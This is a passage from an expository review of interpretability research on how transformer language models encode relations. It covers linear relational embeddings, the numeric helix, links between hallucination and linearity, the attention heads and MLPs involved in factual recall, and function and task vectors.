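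Shared properties explain only some of the compression. The 47 original relations overlap little in cross-evaluation, but one network still represented them better than separate low-rank matrices did, so the maps must share some structure even when they cannot replace one another. One plausible explanation is that they read from the same part of the subject's state and write to the same part of the object space, which a common Pₛ and Pₒ would capture.

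If relations have a systematic structure, the network should also produce a good matrix for a relation it was not trained on. The researchers trained it on 59 of the 79 relations and tested it on the vectors of the other 20. It did better than always giving the most common answer for 15 of them, and better than the relation's own Jacobian map for 12. It succeeded only where the training set contained a relation so similar that its map would have worked unchanged. For example, the network had learned to identify a new relation as being about countries and reuse the map for countries. This strongly supports the property reading, at least for these relations. Adding nonlinear layers to process the relation's vector made no substantial difference.

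### What arithmetic adds

The network was also trained on arithmetic, with "plus 6" or "minus 50" treated as a relation between two numbers. Training again excluded a quarter of the 50 relations. Accuracy on these held-out relations averaged 0.96 over three runs.

Reusing the map of a similar relation cannot produce this result. "Plus 7" and "plus 6" have different answers for every starting number, so a network that substituted one map for the other would always be wrong. A coarse property of the subject isn't enough either, because the number 13 goes with 19 in one relation and 10 in another, and both answers are of the same type. The network has to construct a new matrix that depends on the relation.

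The way GPT-J represents numbers offers a possible explanation. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that it places them on a generalised helix. One coordinate grows steadily with the number, and other pairs of coordinates go around circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle of period 10, for instance, all numbers with the same last digit are at the same place. For a number a and a period T, the two coordinates are

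cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

Adding k rotates the point, as in Paccanaro and Hinton's example with digits:

cos(2π(a + k)/T) = cos(2πk/T) cos(2πa/T) − sin(2πk/T) sin(2πa/T)

sin(2π(a + k)/T) = sin(2πk/T) cos(2πa/T) + cos(2πk/T) sin(2πa/T)

For a fixed k, adding k multiplies a's periodic coordinates by a matrix and adds k to the steady coordinate. The matrix's entries are cos(2πk/T) and sin(2πk/T), which are also the coordinates of k. So if the vector for "plus 7" contains the helix coordinates of 7, a network that computes its matrix linearly from that vector can produce the right rotation without training on "plus 7". Countries and currencies have no comparable rule for calculating one relation's matrix from another's.

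To check that the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark took a sum a′ + b, replaced the hidden state for a′ with a nine-parameter helix fit for a different number a, and measured the change in the score for the answer to a + b. The score rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the true state for a and 6.13 when they inserted a nine-dimensional principal-component approximation. The helix fit also came close to the true state for subtracting 23 (7.05 against 7.45) but did less well for multiplying by 1.5 (5.16 against 7.86). The held-out test uses addition and subtraction.

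This explanation of the 0.96 is an inference. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix on numbers up to 99 and found that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently, while the arithmetic relations include numbers up to 200. Subtraction rotates in the opposite direction, so the relation's vector would also need to encode the sign in a usable form. In the tensor network study, a network given random vectors in place of the relations' vectors could still memorise its training examples but did much worse on held-out pairs. The relations' vectors therefore contain information about the relations that the network needs, but this result does not show that the information takes the form of a helix.

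The result also concerns maps trained on correct sums. It shows that the representations of numbers support a systematic family of operators, which is more than the property reading allows for, but not that GPT-J adds 7 by applying such a matrix.

### Answers about things that don't exist

When a model names a constellation for an invented star, a relation-wide operator could be supplying the answer. Lu and colleagues, who found that models answer such questions more often for more linear relations, measured linearity on real subjects. They fitted an affine map from the subject's middle-layer state to the object's state in a late layer and computed

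Δcos = mean of [cos(Ws + b, o) − cos(s, o)] over held-out pairs

This measure is how much closer the map brings the subject's state to the direction of the object's state. Across 28 relations, its correlation with faithfulness was 0.86 to 0.90.

For the invented subjects, any specific answer counted as a hallucination, since the correct response was to decline. These are three of the answers:

| Invented subject | Question | Δcos of the relation | Answer |
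|---|---|---|---|
| Tedoso Hall | Country | 0.94 | United States |
| Bolo-03459 | Constellation | 0.92 | Scorpius |
| Dalete Systems | Chief executive | 0.62 | Golan Vekstein |

Across the 15 relations, Δcos correlated with the hallucination rate in all four models (Pearson r = 0.58, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.84). Lu and colleagues propose that, for a linear relation, the model has a general scheme that moves almost any subject towards the region where suitable objects are represented. This gives the model a plausible answer, so it may not detect that it lacks information about the subject. It has no such scheme for a nonlinear relation, so it is more likely to decline to answer.

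Their results for real subjects are consistent with this. When a model's answer did not match the dataset, it was more often the right kind of thing for more linear relations, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. When asked for a product's maker, a model might name the wrong company, while one model asked for Yehudi Menuhin's father gave "Salomon Menuhin", who does not seem to exist. But the scoring counted nonexistent people as implausible. It is much easier to invent a person's name than a country's, so some of these correlations could come from the type of answer and not from linearity.

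Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the mechanism is indirect. They fitted the maps to real subjects and did not apply them to the invented ones, so we do not know whether the map for constellations would give Scorpius for Bolo-03459. They also did not edit the models' hidden states to see whether disabling the linear structure would make the models decline to answer more often. The correlations rest on only 15 relations, which differ in ways other than linearity. For example, relations with few common answers may be both easier to fit and easier to guess. When the researchers controlled for the effective number of answers, the link with linearity was still positive but no longer statistically significant (p = 0.088).

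Hallucination also depended on the instructions. In the main test, the models were told to answer with a single short phrase. When the researchers instead told them to answer only if they knew, hallucinations fell to zero or nearly zero in all four models, and the relationship with linearity could no longer be measured reliably. Linearity might therefore affect which guess is available, while the instructions largely determine whether the model guesses.

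Even direct evidence for the mechanism would not favour operators over properties. A set of constellation detectors would also give some constellation the highest score for any input, even a meaningless one. A model can also guess without a good linear map. GPT-J completes "Sam Eastwood's father is named" with "Clint Eastwood", although its linear map for fathers is among the worst. Chanin and colleagues report that it gives the same answer for almost any invented person named Eastwood.

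### Can a map be both?

Whether the maps encode relations or properties depends partly on how broad a property can be. In the one-layer networks that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on random facts, linear maps worked on new subjects even though no two subjects had the same object in a relation. Each correct answer was therefore absent from the map's training data, and detectors fitted to the training answers would have scored zero.

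Yet each subject's vector already contained codes for its answers, and the map only had to extract one of them. The map was therefore a property extractor, though for a property with 4,096 possible values. It was also specific to its relation, because the same subject had up to 16 different answers from the same pool, and the map for one relation would have been useless for another.

Something similar probably happens with capitals in a pretrained model. The entity lens results suggest that a map works well when the subject's state already contains the answer, and a capital is a property of a country in the ordinary sense. But the map must also work for countries and cities outside its examples, which requires the model to encode capitals in a common way that the same map can read. The property reading explains where the information comes from, but the operator reading is still needed to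 explain why one matrix is enough for all the subjects.

Gender has two answers and needs only one direction, so the property reading is simpler and loses nothing. For antonyms and addition, the property reading is hard to state without describing an operation, since the "property" of 13 that the map returns would have to be the number six above it. Most factual relations fall between these cases, and the relations we name do not always correspond one to one with maps. Landmarks and languages can share a map to countries, and the relation between products and their makers may need more than one map. Lu and colleagues found that separate maps for cars and software fitted slightly better than a common map, raising Δcos by 0.018 for cars and 0.009 for software.

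Cross-evaluation has mostly compared relations with different subjects, which limits what it can show. A landmark usually has only one associated country, so a map that finds "the country connected with this thing" will look correct whatever the relation. A harder test would use two relations that give the same subject different answers of the same type, such as the years in which a war began and ended. If the map for the start year still gave the start year when scored against end years, its score would be low, which would show that it is specific to its relation. If it gave either year more or less indiscriminately, it would be extracting a property of the subject. Maps for arithmetic relations clearly pass this kind of test, but maps for relations about people, places and things have not been tested this way on a comparable scale.

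## Which parts of the transformer carry out the mapping?

An LRE replaces many layers of attention and MLPs with a single map. Each attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head copies its own kind of information from one position to another. The map might approximate one component that performs most of the computation, or it might only describe the combined effect of many components.

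### Three stages of factual recall

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied how GPT-J and a 48-layer version of GPT-2 complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". For each model, it used about 1,200 facts that the model got right, and found that completion happens in three stages.

The early MLPs first add information about the subject to the state at its last token. Applying the unembedding to that state ranks the vocabulary, and the share of the top 50 tokens that appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject measures how much information was added. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's top tokens included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In GPT-2, switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at the subject's last token lowered the share by about 88%, while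 switching off attention lowered it by less than 30%.

Tokens receive information only from earlier tokens, so the state at "Music" cannot depend on the words "is owned by". *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* adds that the lookup depends largely on the subject's name rather than the text before it. This would explain why Hernandez and colleagues could take Kenya's state from a text containing only the word "Kenya".

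Next, the relation reaches the last token of the prompt. The researchers blocked the last token from attending to earlier tokens, in several neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the words that express the relation lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, but the largest drop came in later layers. The last token therefore has information about the relation before it receives the important information about the subject.

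In the upper layers, attention heads then extract the requested attribute. The researchers applied the unembedding to what each attention layer added at the last token, and in 68% of cases the model's answer was the top token for at least one layer. The figure for MLPs was 31%. When attention extracted an answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so the heads did more than pass on the subject's most prominent attribute.

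These measurements apply the unembedding to vectors from intermediate layers, which is an approximation, especially in early layers. But if the account is right, an LRE starts after most of the enrichment and mainly has to approximate the extraction. Because the template is fixed, the relation should reach the last token in much the same form for every subject.

### What later work has changed

Later studies broadly support these stages but find the work spread over more components. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers a subject has to pass through before LLaMA 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B can recall a fact about it. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they processed Merkel's state through a few chosen layers and gave the other layers states from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model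 still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers.

On average, the subject needed no further processing after about layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. Most facts required several layers, which were often not adjacent. For about 80% of facts, the search found a different set of layers, usually deeper, that could do the same job. Hochman and colleagues caution that the model may not normally use these alternatives.

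In one of their tests, they gave the later layers the finished subject state but replaced all of the subject's earlier states, and LLaMA failed on 45% of facts. In those cases, other tokens had apparently collected information about the subject before its state was complete. An LRE takes a single state as input, so when it is applied to a new subject, it misses any information that has already moved to another token.

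The component responsible for enrichment may also differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) added noise to the subject and then restored the output of one component at a time. Restoring early MLPs helped most in GPT and LLaMA models, but restoring early attention layers helped most in Qwen-based models. Disrupting those attention layers in a follow-up test had little effect, although removing their output entirely supported the original finding. The early enrichment stage itself seems widespread. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found it in every language model tested, but not in vision-language models of the LLaVA type, which receive the subject as an image.

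Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, revised the account of extraction. Working mainly with Pythia-2.8b, they calculated how much each component at the last token directly raised the score of each possible answer. They also separated what a head took from the subject's tokens from what it took from the relation's tokens. For a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four kinds of contribution:

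| Component | Main source of information | Answers it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | The subject | Italy, and sometimes other facts about the Colosseum |
| Relation heads | The words for the relation | Many countries, including Italy |
| Mixed heads | Both | Many countries, but Italy most of all |
| MLPs | Probably the words for the relation | Many countries, including Italy |

Most of these contributions cannot produce the answer alone, but Italy has the highest total when the model adds them up. Subject heads are not very selective. One raised the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt was about his country.

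This division resembles the two terms of an LRE. The relation heads and MLPs add nearly the same thing for every subject, so their effect would be mostly in the constant **b**. The subject heads' contribution varies with the subject, so it would be in **Ws**. This correspondence is an inference, because Chughtai and colleagues did not estimate LREs and used a small handwritten dataset of facts. It fits the earlier finding that a constant alone works fairly well for the colours of things.

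Two other studies examined where the model's information about the relation comes from. *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Wang and Xu, 2025) swapped hidden states between prompts with different subjects or relations, and concluded that the states at the relation's tokens determine the function while those at the subject's tokens supply its input. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) trained linear classifiers to distinguish five relations from the outputs of individual heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 91% with the heads' full outputs but only 65% with the part that came from the subject's last token, so much of the information about the relation comes from elsewhere in the text.

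### An attention head as a linear map

The output of a head at the last token is a weighted sum over the tokens it can attend to:

head output = sum over tokens j of aⱼ M xⱼ / rⱼ

Here xⱼ is the hidden state at token j, and rⱼ is the number normalisation divides it by. The attention weight aⱼ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the head takes from token j. M is the product of the head's value and output weight matrices, and does not change after training. The formula leaves out constant terms.

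The subject's last token, with state s, contributes

(a / r) M s

If a and r stay the same from one subject to the next, this is one fixed matrix applied to s. For example, suppose M moves the first coordinate to the second position and sets the first to zero, and a / r is 0.8. The fixed matrix then has 0.8 as its only nonzero entry, so a state of (3, 1) for France contributes (0, 2.4), and a state of (5, 2) for Japan contributes (0, 4).

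When several heads attend to the subject, their contributions add up, which suggests an approximate formula for the matrix of an LRE:

W ≈ sum over heads h of (aₕ / rₕ) Mₕ

This simplification treats the subject's state as the same in every layer and ignores what later layers do with the heads' outputs. But it shows how one model could have a different linear map for each relation. The matrices Mₕ are the same for all relations, but the relation changes the weights aₕ by affecting where each head attends. The small network described in the previous section builds its matrices in a similar way.

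### Where the nonlinearity enters

In a real model, a and r depend on the subject. To calculate the attention weight, the head first gives the subject's token a score,

(Qx) · (Ks) / √d

where Q and K are two more fixed matrices, x is the state at the last token, and d is the number of coordinates the head works with. A softmax then turns the scores of all the tokens into attention weights. The subject's state therefore affects both what the head copies and how much of it. If the multiplier is 0.8 for France but 0.4 for Japan, the contributions in the example become (0, 2.4) and (0, 2). France now has the larger one, although Japan's first coordinate is larger.

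The Jacobian includes this effect. If we keep r fixed at 1, the Jacobian of the subject's contribution is

J = aM + (Ms)gᵀ

where g contains the slopes of the attention weight a with respect to s. Holding the attention weights fixed would leave only aM. Hernandez and colleagues use the full Jacobian, so their maps also reflect how attention shifts when the subject's state changes slightly.

Normalisation is nonlinear because r is calculated from the state itself. If the states of all subjects have a similar size, r is nearly constant and adds little error to a linear approximation.

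In the MLPs, the nonlinearity comes from the activation function. Several current models use Swish, x × sigmoid(x), in which the sigmoid acts as a gate that opens from 0 to 1 as x increases. At x = 2, the gate is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Holding the gate at 0.88 gives the linear function 0.88x, which matches Swish at x = 2 but gives 0.88 instead of the true value of 0.73 at x = 1. The tangent at x = 2 also accounts for the gate's change and gives 0.67 at x = 1, which is closer to the true value.

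Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, held all three sources of nonlinearity (attention weights, normalisation scales and MLP gates) fixed at once. Each model then became a set of matrices, one per input token, whose combined output matched the model's own to about one part in a million. The method worked in Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and several other families. However, each set of matrices is accurate only for the text from which Golden computed it.

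An LRE, by contrast, uses one matrix for many countries. This works only if the attention weights, scales and gates change little between countries, or if their changes have little net effect. Using the same template for every country makes this more plausible, because the last token's attention queries are then similar each time.

### An MLP update that turns a country into its capital

Geva and colleagues found that attention usually extracts the answer. But an MLP can also appear to perform the final step. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-2 Medium one example of a country and its capital, followed by a question about Poland. They applied the unembedding to the last token's state after each layer. The top token was "Poland" from layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. On average, the subject also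 appeared before the answer in models from the smallest GPT-2 to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

The change to "Warsaw" came from the MLP in layer 19, which added one vector to the state. To find out whether this vector was specific to Poland, the researchers saved it and inserted it into texts unrelated to capitals. One text repeated "table mug free China" and stopped just before the next "China". The model would normally continue with "China", but when the saved vector replaced the outputs of the MLPs in layers 18 to 23, "Beijing" became the top token.

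The effect was weaker across the full set of 248 countries and territories. The right capital rose from roughly 10th place to 3rd on average and ranked first 21.3% of the time, but in about 37% of cases the vector had no real effect. The vector for capitalising a word ranked the right answer first 53.5% of the time, and the vector for putting a verb in the past tense did so 7.8% of the time. In GPT-J, the method worked well for capitalising words but less well for capital cities and the past tense. It worked only for one-to-one relations, as we would expect of a translation.

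The vector was the same for every country, so it cannot have made the model choose Beijing over Warsaw. The information that picked out the right capital must have come from the state to which the vector was added, or from the attention heads, which the researchers left running. Some of the errors support this. For Armenia, the model gave Vienna, which might happen if the vector raises the scores of capitals in general and the information about Armenia is too weak to select the right one. The MLPs that Chughtai and colleagues studied also raised the scores of many possible answers about equally.

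MLPs seem to matter most when the answer is missing from the text. When the prompt stated that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, "Warsaw" became the top prediction by layer 16, without "Poland" appearing there first. Merullo and colleagues also removed 24 MLPs from BLOOM and tested it on questions about the colours of objects. Accuracy fell by only 17% when the model could copy the expected answer, "brown", from the text, but dropped to 1% when it had to capitalize it to "Brown".

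### Relations in the weights of attention heads

Because a head's matrix M is fixed, researchers can look for relations in it without running the model. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, multiplied the embedding of a word such as "France" by a head's matrix and then by the unembedding, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A head's score for the capital relation is the share of countries whose capital is among the 10 highest-scoring tokens, or the top 25 in Llama-3.1. They did this for 20 relations in six models.

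These scores correspond fairly well to what the heads do when the model runs. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the scores and the heads' actual outputs was 0.85 for capitals and 0.85 to 0.86 for comparatives, but only 0.46 to 0.49 for the relation between companies and products.

The researchers also removed the heads that scored highest for a relation, up to 150 of them in Pythia 12B, and measured the model's accuracy:

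| Relation | All heads present | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Country to language | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Object to its category | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

Removing the heads for capitals did not lower the average accuracy on other relations (0.89 before and 0.90 after). The heads for comparatives were less specialised, and removing them lowered accuracy on other relations from 0.92 to 0.63. The drops were often smaller in the Llama-3.1 models.

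This is strong evidence that the model needs these heads for the relation, but it does not show that any one of them is the relation's operator. A head counted as implementing a relation if it placed the right token near the top for as few as 15% of the pairs, and many heads had intermediate scores. Heads also often implemented several relations, sometimes of quite different kinds.

The method uses word embeddings rather than enriched middle-layer states, so its results suggest that some heads connect countries to capitals through their own weights. Geva and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They found the subject and answer paired in the weights of some head in 30% of the cases where attention extracted an answer in GPT-2, and in 39% of such cases in GPT-J. A head can therefore supply part of the association rather than only select from what the MLPs have added, although the embedding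 of "France" may already contain some information about Paris.

### Vector arithmetic in head subspaces

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used head weights to test whether the old arithmetic of word vectors works inside Llama-2-7b. They chose 80 "concept induction heads", which copy the meaning of earlier words, and added up their matrices:

L = M₁ + M₂ + … + M₈₀

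They then multiplied the middle-layer states of four words by L and checked whether

L(Athens) − L(Greece) + L(China)

was closer to L(Beijing) than to L of any other word in the task. Accuracy was 80%, compared with 47% for the original hidden states. A different set of heads, which copy exact tokens, worked better for changes of spelling, such as "coding" − "code" + "dance" = "dancing". The sum of all the model's heads did worse than the right selection on most tasks.

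L probably helps because it removes much of the information in a hidden state that is irrelevant to a given analogy, such as how the word is spelled. The full space has 4,096 dimensions, but keeping only the 256 largest singular values of L did not reduce accuracy. In the part of the space that remains, going from a country to its capital is approximately the same as adding a fixed vector v: L(capital) ≈ L(country) + v. The same L works for many relations, with a different v for each.

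This is still quite different from an LRE. Both words' states come from the same middle layer, while an LRE predicts a last-layer state. The search also considered only words from the same task, so there were far fewer possible wrong answers than when a model chooses from its whole vocabulary. The arithmetic failed on opposites, as any translation must for a symmetric relation, and did poorly on several relations where many subjects share an answer. The experiment shows how the model arranges countries and capitals, but does not establish that it adds v when it answers a question.

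### Does any component implement the LRE?

In principle, a single component could carry out the mapping. Ravfogel and colleagues' theory of fact storage includes a version of their small network with no MLP, in which one attention head per relation selects the answer from the subject's vector. The matrix of such a head would practically be an LRE.

Evidence from pretrained models suggests that the mapping is a sum of contributions from several components. Many heads contribute to the same relation, and part of the answer comes from heads and MLPs that barely respond to the subject. The rank of the maps also suggests that more than one head is involved. In Llama-2-7b, hidden states have 4,096 coordinates and each layer has 32 heads, so one head's matrix has a rank of at most 4,096 / 32 = 128. Chanin and colleagues' inverted maps for the same model worked best at a rank of about 200.

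An LRE is therefore best understood as a summary of what the model's components contribute, where W represents the contributions that vary with the subject and b represents those that are much the same for every subject. The summary can still be accurate, particularly for relations such as capitals, where the model can no longer answer once a limited set of heads is removed. The studies described here do not divide an LRE's Jacobian among individual heads and MLPs. Doing so would show how much of W comes from the heads that Elhelo and Geva identified, and whether maps are poor for the relations where attention weights and MLP gates change most between subjects.

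## What are function vectors and task vectors, and what can they do?

An LRE describes how a model gets from France to Paris once the text has made clear that it is about capitals. The text can name the relation, as in "The capital of France is", or give only examples. After "Japan → Tokyo, Chile → Santiago, France →", a good model continues with "Paris", although the word "capital" never appears. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model performs a task shown by examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. In 2023, two groups independently found that they could take a single vector from such a prompt and insert it into a text without examples, and the model would name capitals there too.

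### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, build their vector from the outputs of attention heads. For capitals in GPT-J, the procedure is as follows:

1. Write 100 prompts, each with ten countries and their capitals, then an eleventh country whose capital the model has to supply. Use only prompts that the model completes correctly.
2. Record what each of GPT-J's 448 heads adds to the hidden state at the last token, and average each head's output over the 100 prompts.
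3. In other prompts, shuffle the capitals, so that Japan might appear with Santiago. These examples no longer show the task, and the model gives the right answer less often.
4. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, replacing one head's output at the last token with that head's average from step 2. Measure how much this raises the probability of the right capital, then do the same for every other head.
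5. Repeat all this for other tasks, average each head's effect over the tasks, and select the ten heads with the largest effects.
6. Add up the ten heads' averages for capitals. The sum is the function vector for capitals.

If ā is a head's average output on the correct prompts, then for a shuffled prompt that ends with Kenya,

effect of head h = p(Nairobi, with āₕ in place of the head's output) − p(Nairobi)

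v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀

Suppose the model gives "Nairobi" a probability of 0.20 on the shuffled prompt and 0.25 after the replacement. The head's effect is then 0.05, about the size of the largest average effect in GPT-J, so no single head restores the task by itself.

Every task uses the same ten heads, so the vectors for capitals and plurals differ only in those heads' average outputs. At the last token, these heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, such as "Tokyo" and "Santiago". To use a vector, Todd and colleagues add it to the hidden state at the last token of a new text, about a third of the way through the model (after layer 9 in GPT-J).

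They tested more than 40 tasks in GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and three sizes of Llama 2. The table gives the average accuracy on six of them: capitals, antonyms, plurals, past tenses, capitalisation and translation from English to French. The average includes only questions the model answers correctly after ten proper examples, so 100% would mean the vector fully replaces the examples.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
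|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vector works much better after shuffled examples than with no examples. Shuffled examples still show the layout of the prompt and the kind of answer to give, so the vector has less to supply. With the vector and no examples, GPT-J's accuracy on the six tasks ranged from 20% for past tenses to 83% for capitals.

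The vector for capitals also changes how GPT-J continues ordinary sentences. After "When you think of Netherlands,", the model normally writes about tulips, windmills and cheese. When Todd and colleagues added the vector at the last token and at each new token, it wrote "you think of Amsterdam" instead. Across countries, the capital appeared within ten tokens 72% of the time, compared with 7% without the vector. For "A couple of years ago I visited", the figures were 57% and 4%. Neither prompt mentions capitals, so the vector must be supplying the relation.

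### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, use a simpler method that doesn't search over attention heads. Their "task vector" is a hidden state, though they borrowed the name from earlier work on directions in a model's weight space.

To get the vector for capitals, researchers give the model some examples followed by a dummy country, as in "Japan → Tokyo, Chile → Santiago, Spain →". The vector is the hidden state at the last arrow after a middle layer. They then run the model on "Kenya →" alone and, after the same layer, replace the arrow's hidden state with the vector. The later layers can still get "Kenya" from its own token, but information from the examples reaches them only through the vector.

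The dummy country keeps the correct answer out of the saved state. If the first prompt had ended with Kenya, the state at the arrow might already have contained "Nairobi", and moving the state would have moved the answer with it. Because the prompt ended with Spain, the state could at most contain "Madrid", which is wrong for Kenya.

The researchers tested 18 tasks in seven models and chose the layer by trial for each model. With the vector, the models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples. Without the vector or examples, they reached only 10 to 20%. These are some of the results for capitals:

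| Model | Country alone | With task vector | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

In an ordinary prompt, the later layers still have access to the examples and might use them directly instead of the state at the arrow. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave LLaMA 7B examples of one task and inserted the task vector for another. When the examples showed verbs changed to the past tense and the vector came from prompts for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other conflicts, one about letters and one about lists, it performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers therefore rely mainly on the vector even when the examples are available.

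Todd and colleagues also tried whole hidden states, but they added the average state to the new text's hidden state instead of overwriting it. In GPT-J without examples, this scored 9.5% on the six tasks, compared with 57.5% for the sum of ten heads. This is only weak evidence against task vectors, because overwriting also removes the old state and Hendel and colleagues searched for the best layer. But it suggests that a whole state contains a lot that interferes when added to another state, and that selecting heads filters some of this out.

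### How do these vectors differ from an LRE?

An LRE is a map that the researcher applies to an entity's hidden state, such as France's, in place of the model's layers. A function vector is instead an input that makes the model's own layers find the capital. It doesn't depend on the entity, so the same vector is used for France and Kenya. Todd and colleagues compare it to a function reference in programming, a value that identifies which function to run but doesn't perform the computation.

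A faithful LRE is therefore evidence that the step from subject to object is close to affine, while a working function vector is evidence that the model represents which task to perform in a form that researchers can move to another text. A function vector can work even if the mapping from subject to object is highly nonlinear, since the model's nonlinear layers process the vector and the country together.

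An LRE can also work for a relation when a function vector does not. In GPT-J, the LRE for the sport an athlete plays scores well on both faithfulness and causality, but Todd and colleagues found that the function vector for the same relation had little effect.

### Which words do the vectors encode?

If we apply the unembedding directly to GPT-J's capitals vector, the top five tokens are "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". The plurals vector gives plural nouns, and the antonyms vector gives words related to opposition, such as "counterpart" and "negate". The vector for translation into French gives mostly meaningless fragments.

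The capitals vector might only make the names of capitals more likely, leaving the model to choose the one that fits the country. To test this, Todd and colleagues constructed new vectors that give nearly the same token probabilities as the original. A vector that matched the top 100 tokens was 58% accurate on capitals, compared with 83% for the original function vector, and 5% accurate on antonyms, compared with 48%. Matching the whole vocabulary raised accuracy on antonyms to 40% but lowered it on capitals to 29%. The capitals scores varied by more than 15 points between runs, so it is uncertain which of the two constructed vectors does better on that task. Raising the probability of the top tokens evidently accounts for part of the function vector's effect on capitals, but very little of its effect on antonyms.

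Results for task vectors are similarly mixed. In LLaMA 13B, Hendel and colleagues found "Paris", "capital" and "cities" among the top tokens for the capitals task. In Pythia 12B, the top tokens were "the", "in", "a" and single letters, although task vectors also worked in that model.

### Adding vectors to combine tasks

Todd and colleagues also tested whether they could build the vector for a new task from the vectors for others. They gave the model a list such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and defined four tasks: copy the first word, copy the last word, give the capital of the first country, and give the capital of the last. If a task's vector is the sum of one part that selects a word and another that says what to do with it, then

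(first + capital) + (last + copy) − (first + copy) = last + capital

The three vectors on the left would give "Rome", "France" and "Italy" for this list. The combined vector should give "Paris". The researchers compared it with ten examples of the task and with a function vector extracted from such examples in the usual way:

| Model | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
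| GPT-J | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

In GPT-J, the combined vector did better than the examples, but in Llama 2 13B it did much worse, so the GPT-J result does not hold for all models. Results on other tasks were just as uneven. For translating the last word into French, GPT-J scored only 0.06 with the combined vector, while Llama 2 70B scored 0.17 with it and 0.84 with ten examples. For giving the capitalised first letter of the last word, GPT-J scored 0.95 with the combined vector and 0.75 with examples.

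Todd and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic works when a model uses separate mechanisms to find a word and to transform it. The experiment supports this for some tasks, but it does not involve applying one relation to the result of another.

### Do instructions and examples produce the same vector?

A prompt can also state the task directly, as in "Map a country to its capital city", followed by "Egypt". The model should answer "Cairo", as it would after seeing examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted the method for extracting function vectors to test whether instructions and examples lead to the same internal representation.

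They had a large model write many instructions for each of about 50 tasks and used the five that worked best. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so for the corrupted prompts they replaced it with unrelated text of similar probability: random tokens, real passages, or an instruction for a different task. The rest of the procedure was the same, except that they selected 20 heads.

In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples or instructions from below 20% to above 50%. But the vectors from instructions and those from examples come mostly from different attention heads, sharing 7 of the top 20 in Llama-3.2-3B and only 4 in Llama-3.1-8B.

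Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone, as expected if each carries information the other lacks. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain comes from adding a larger vector. The number of shared heads also depends on the ranking cutoff, because a head ranked 21st counts as absent. The two rankings also use different tests, since one measures how much a head helps the model recover from shuffled answers and the other how much it helps when the instruction is missing. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a common representation that their method misses.

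Training after the initial phase matters more for vectors made from instructions than for those made from examples. In the OLMo-2 models, vectors from examples worked at every stage. Vectors from instructions improved after the model was trained on sample responses and again after it was trained on people's preferences between responses, but the final stage, reinforcement learning, added little. In several cases, an instruction vector from the finished model also worked when added to the base model. The base model could apparently use the vector even though it was poor at producing one from an instruction.

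### Does the format of the prompt matter?

Function vectors work less well when the prompt's layout changes, which suggests that the capitals vector does not stand for the relation alone. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J's vectors on 20 other layouts, with labels such as "Input" and "Output" in place of "Q" and "A". When they added the vectors to prompts without examples, the average accuracy over their six tasks was 40%, lower than in the original layout but far above the 6% without a vector.

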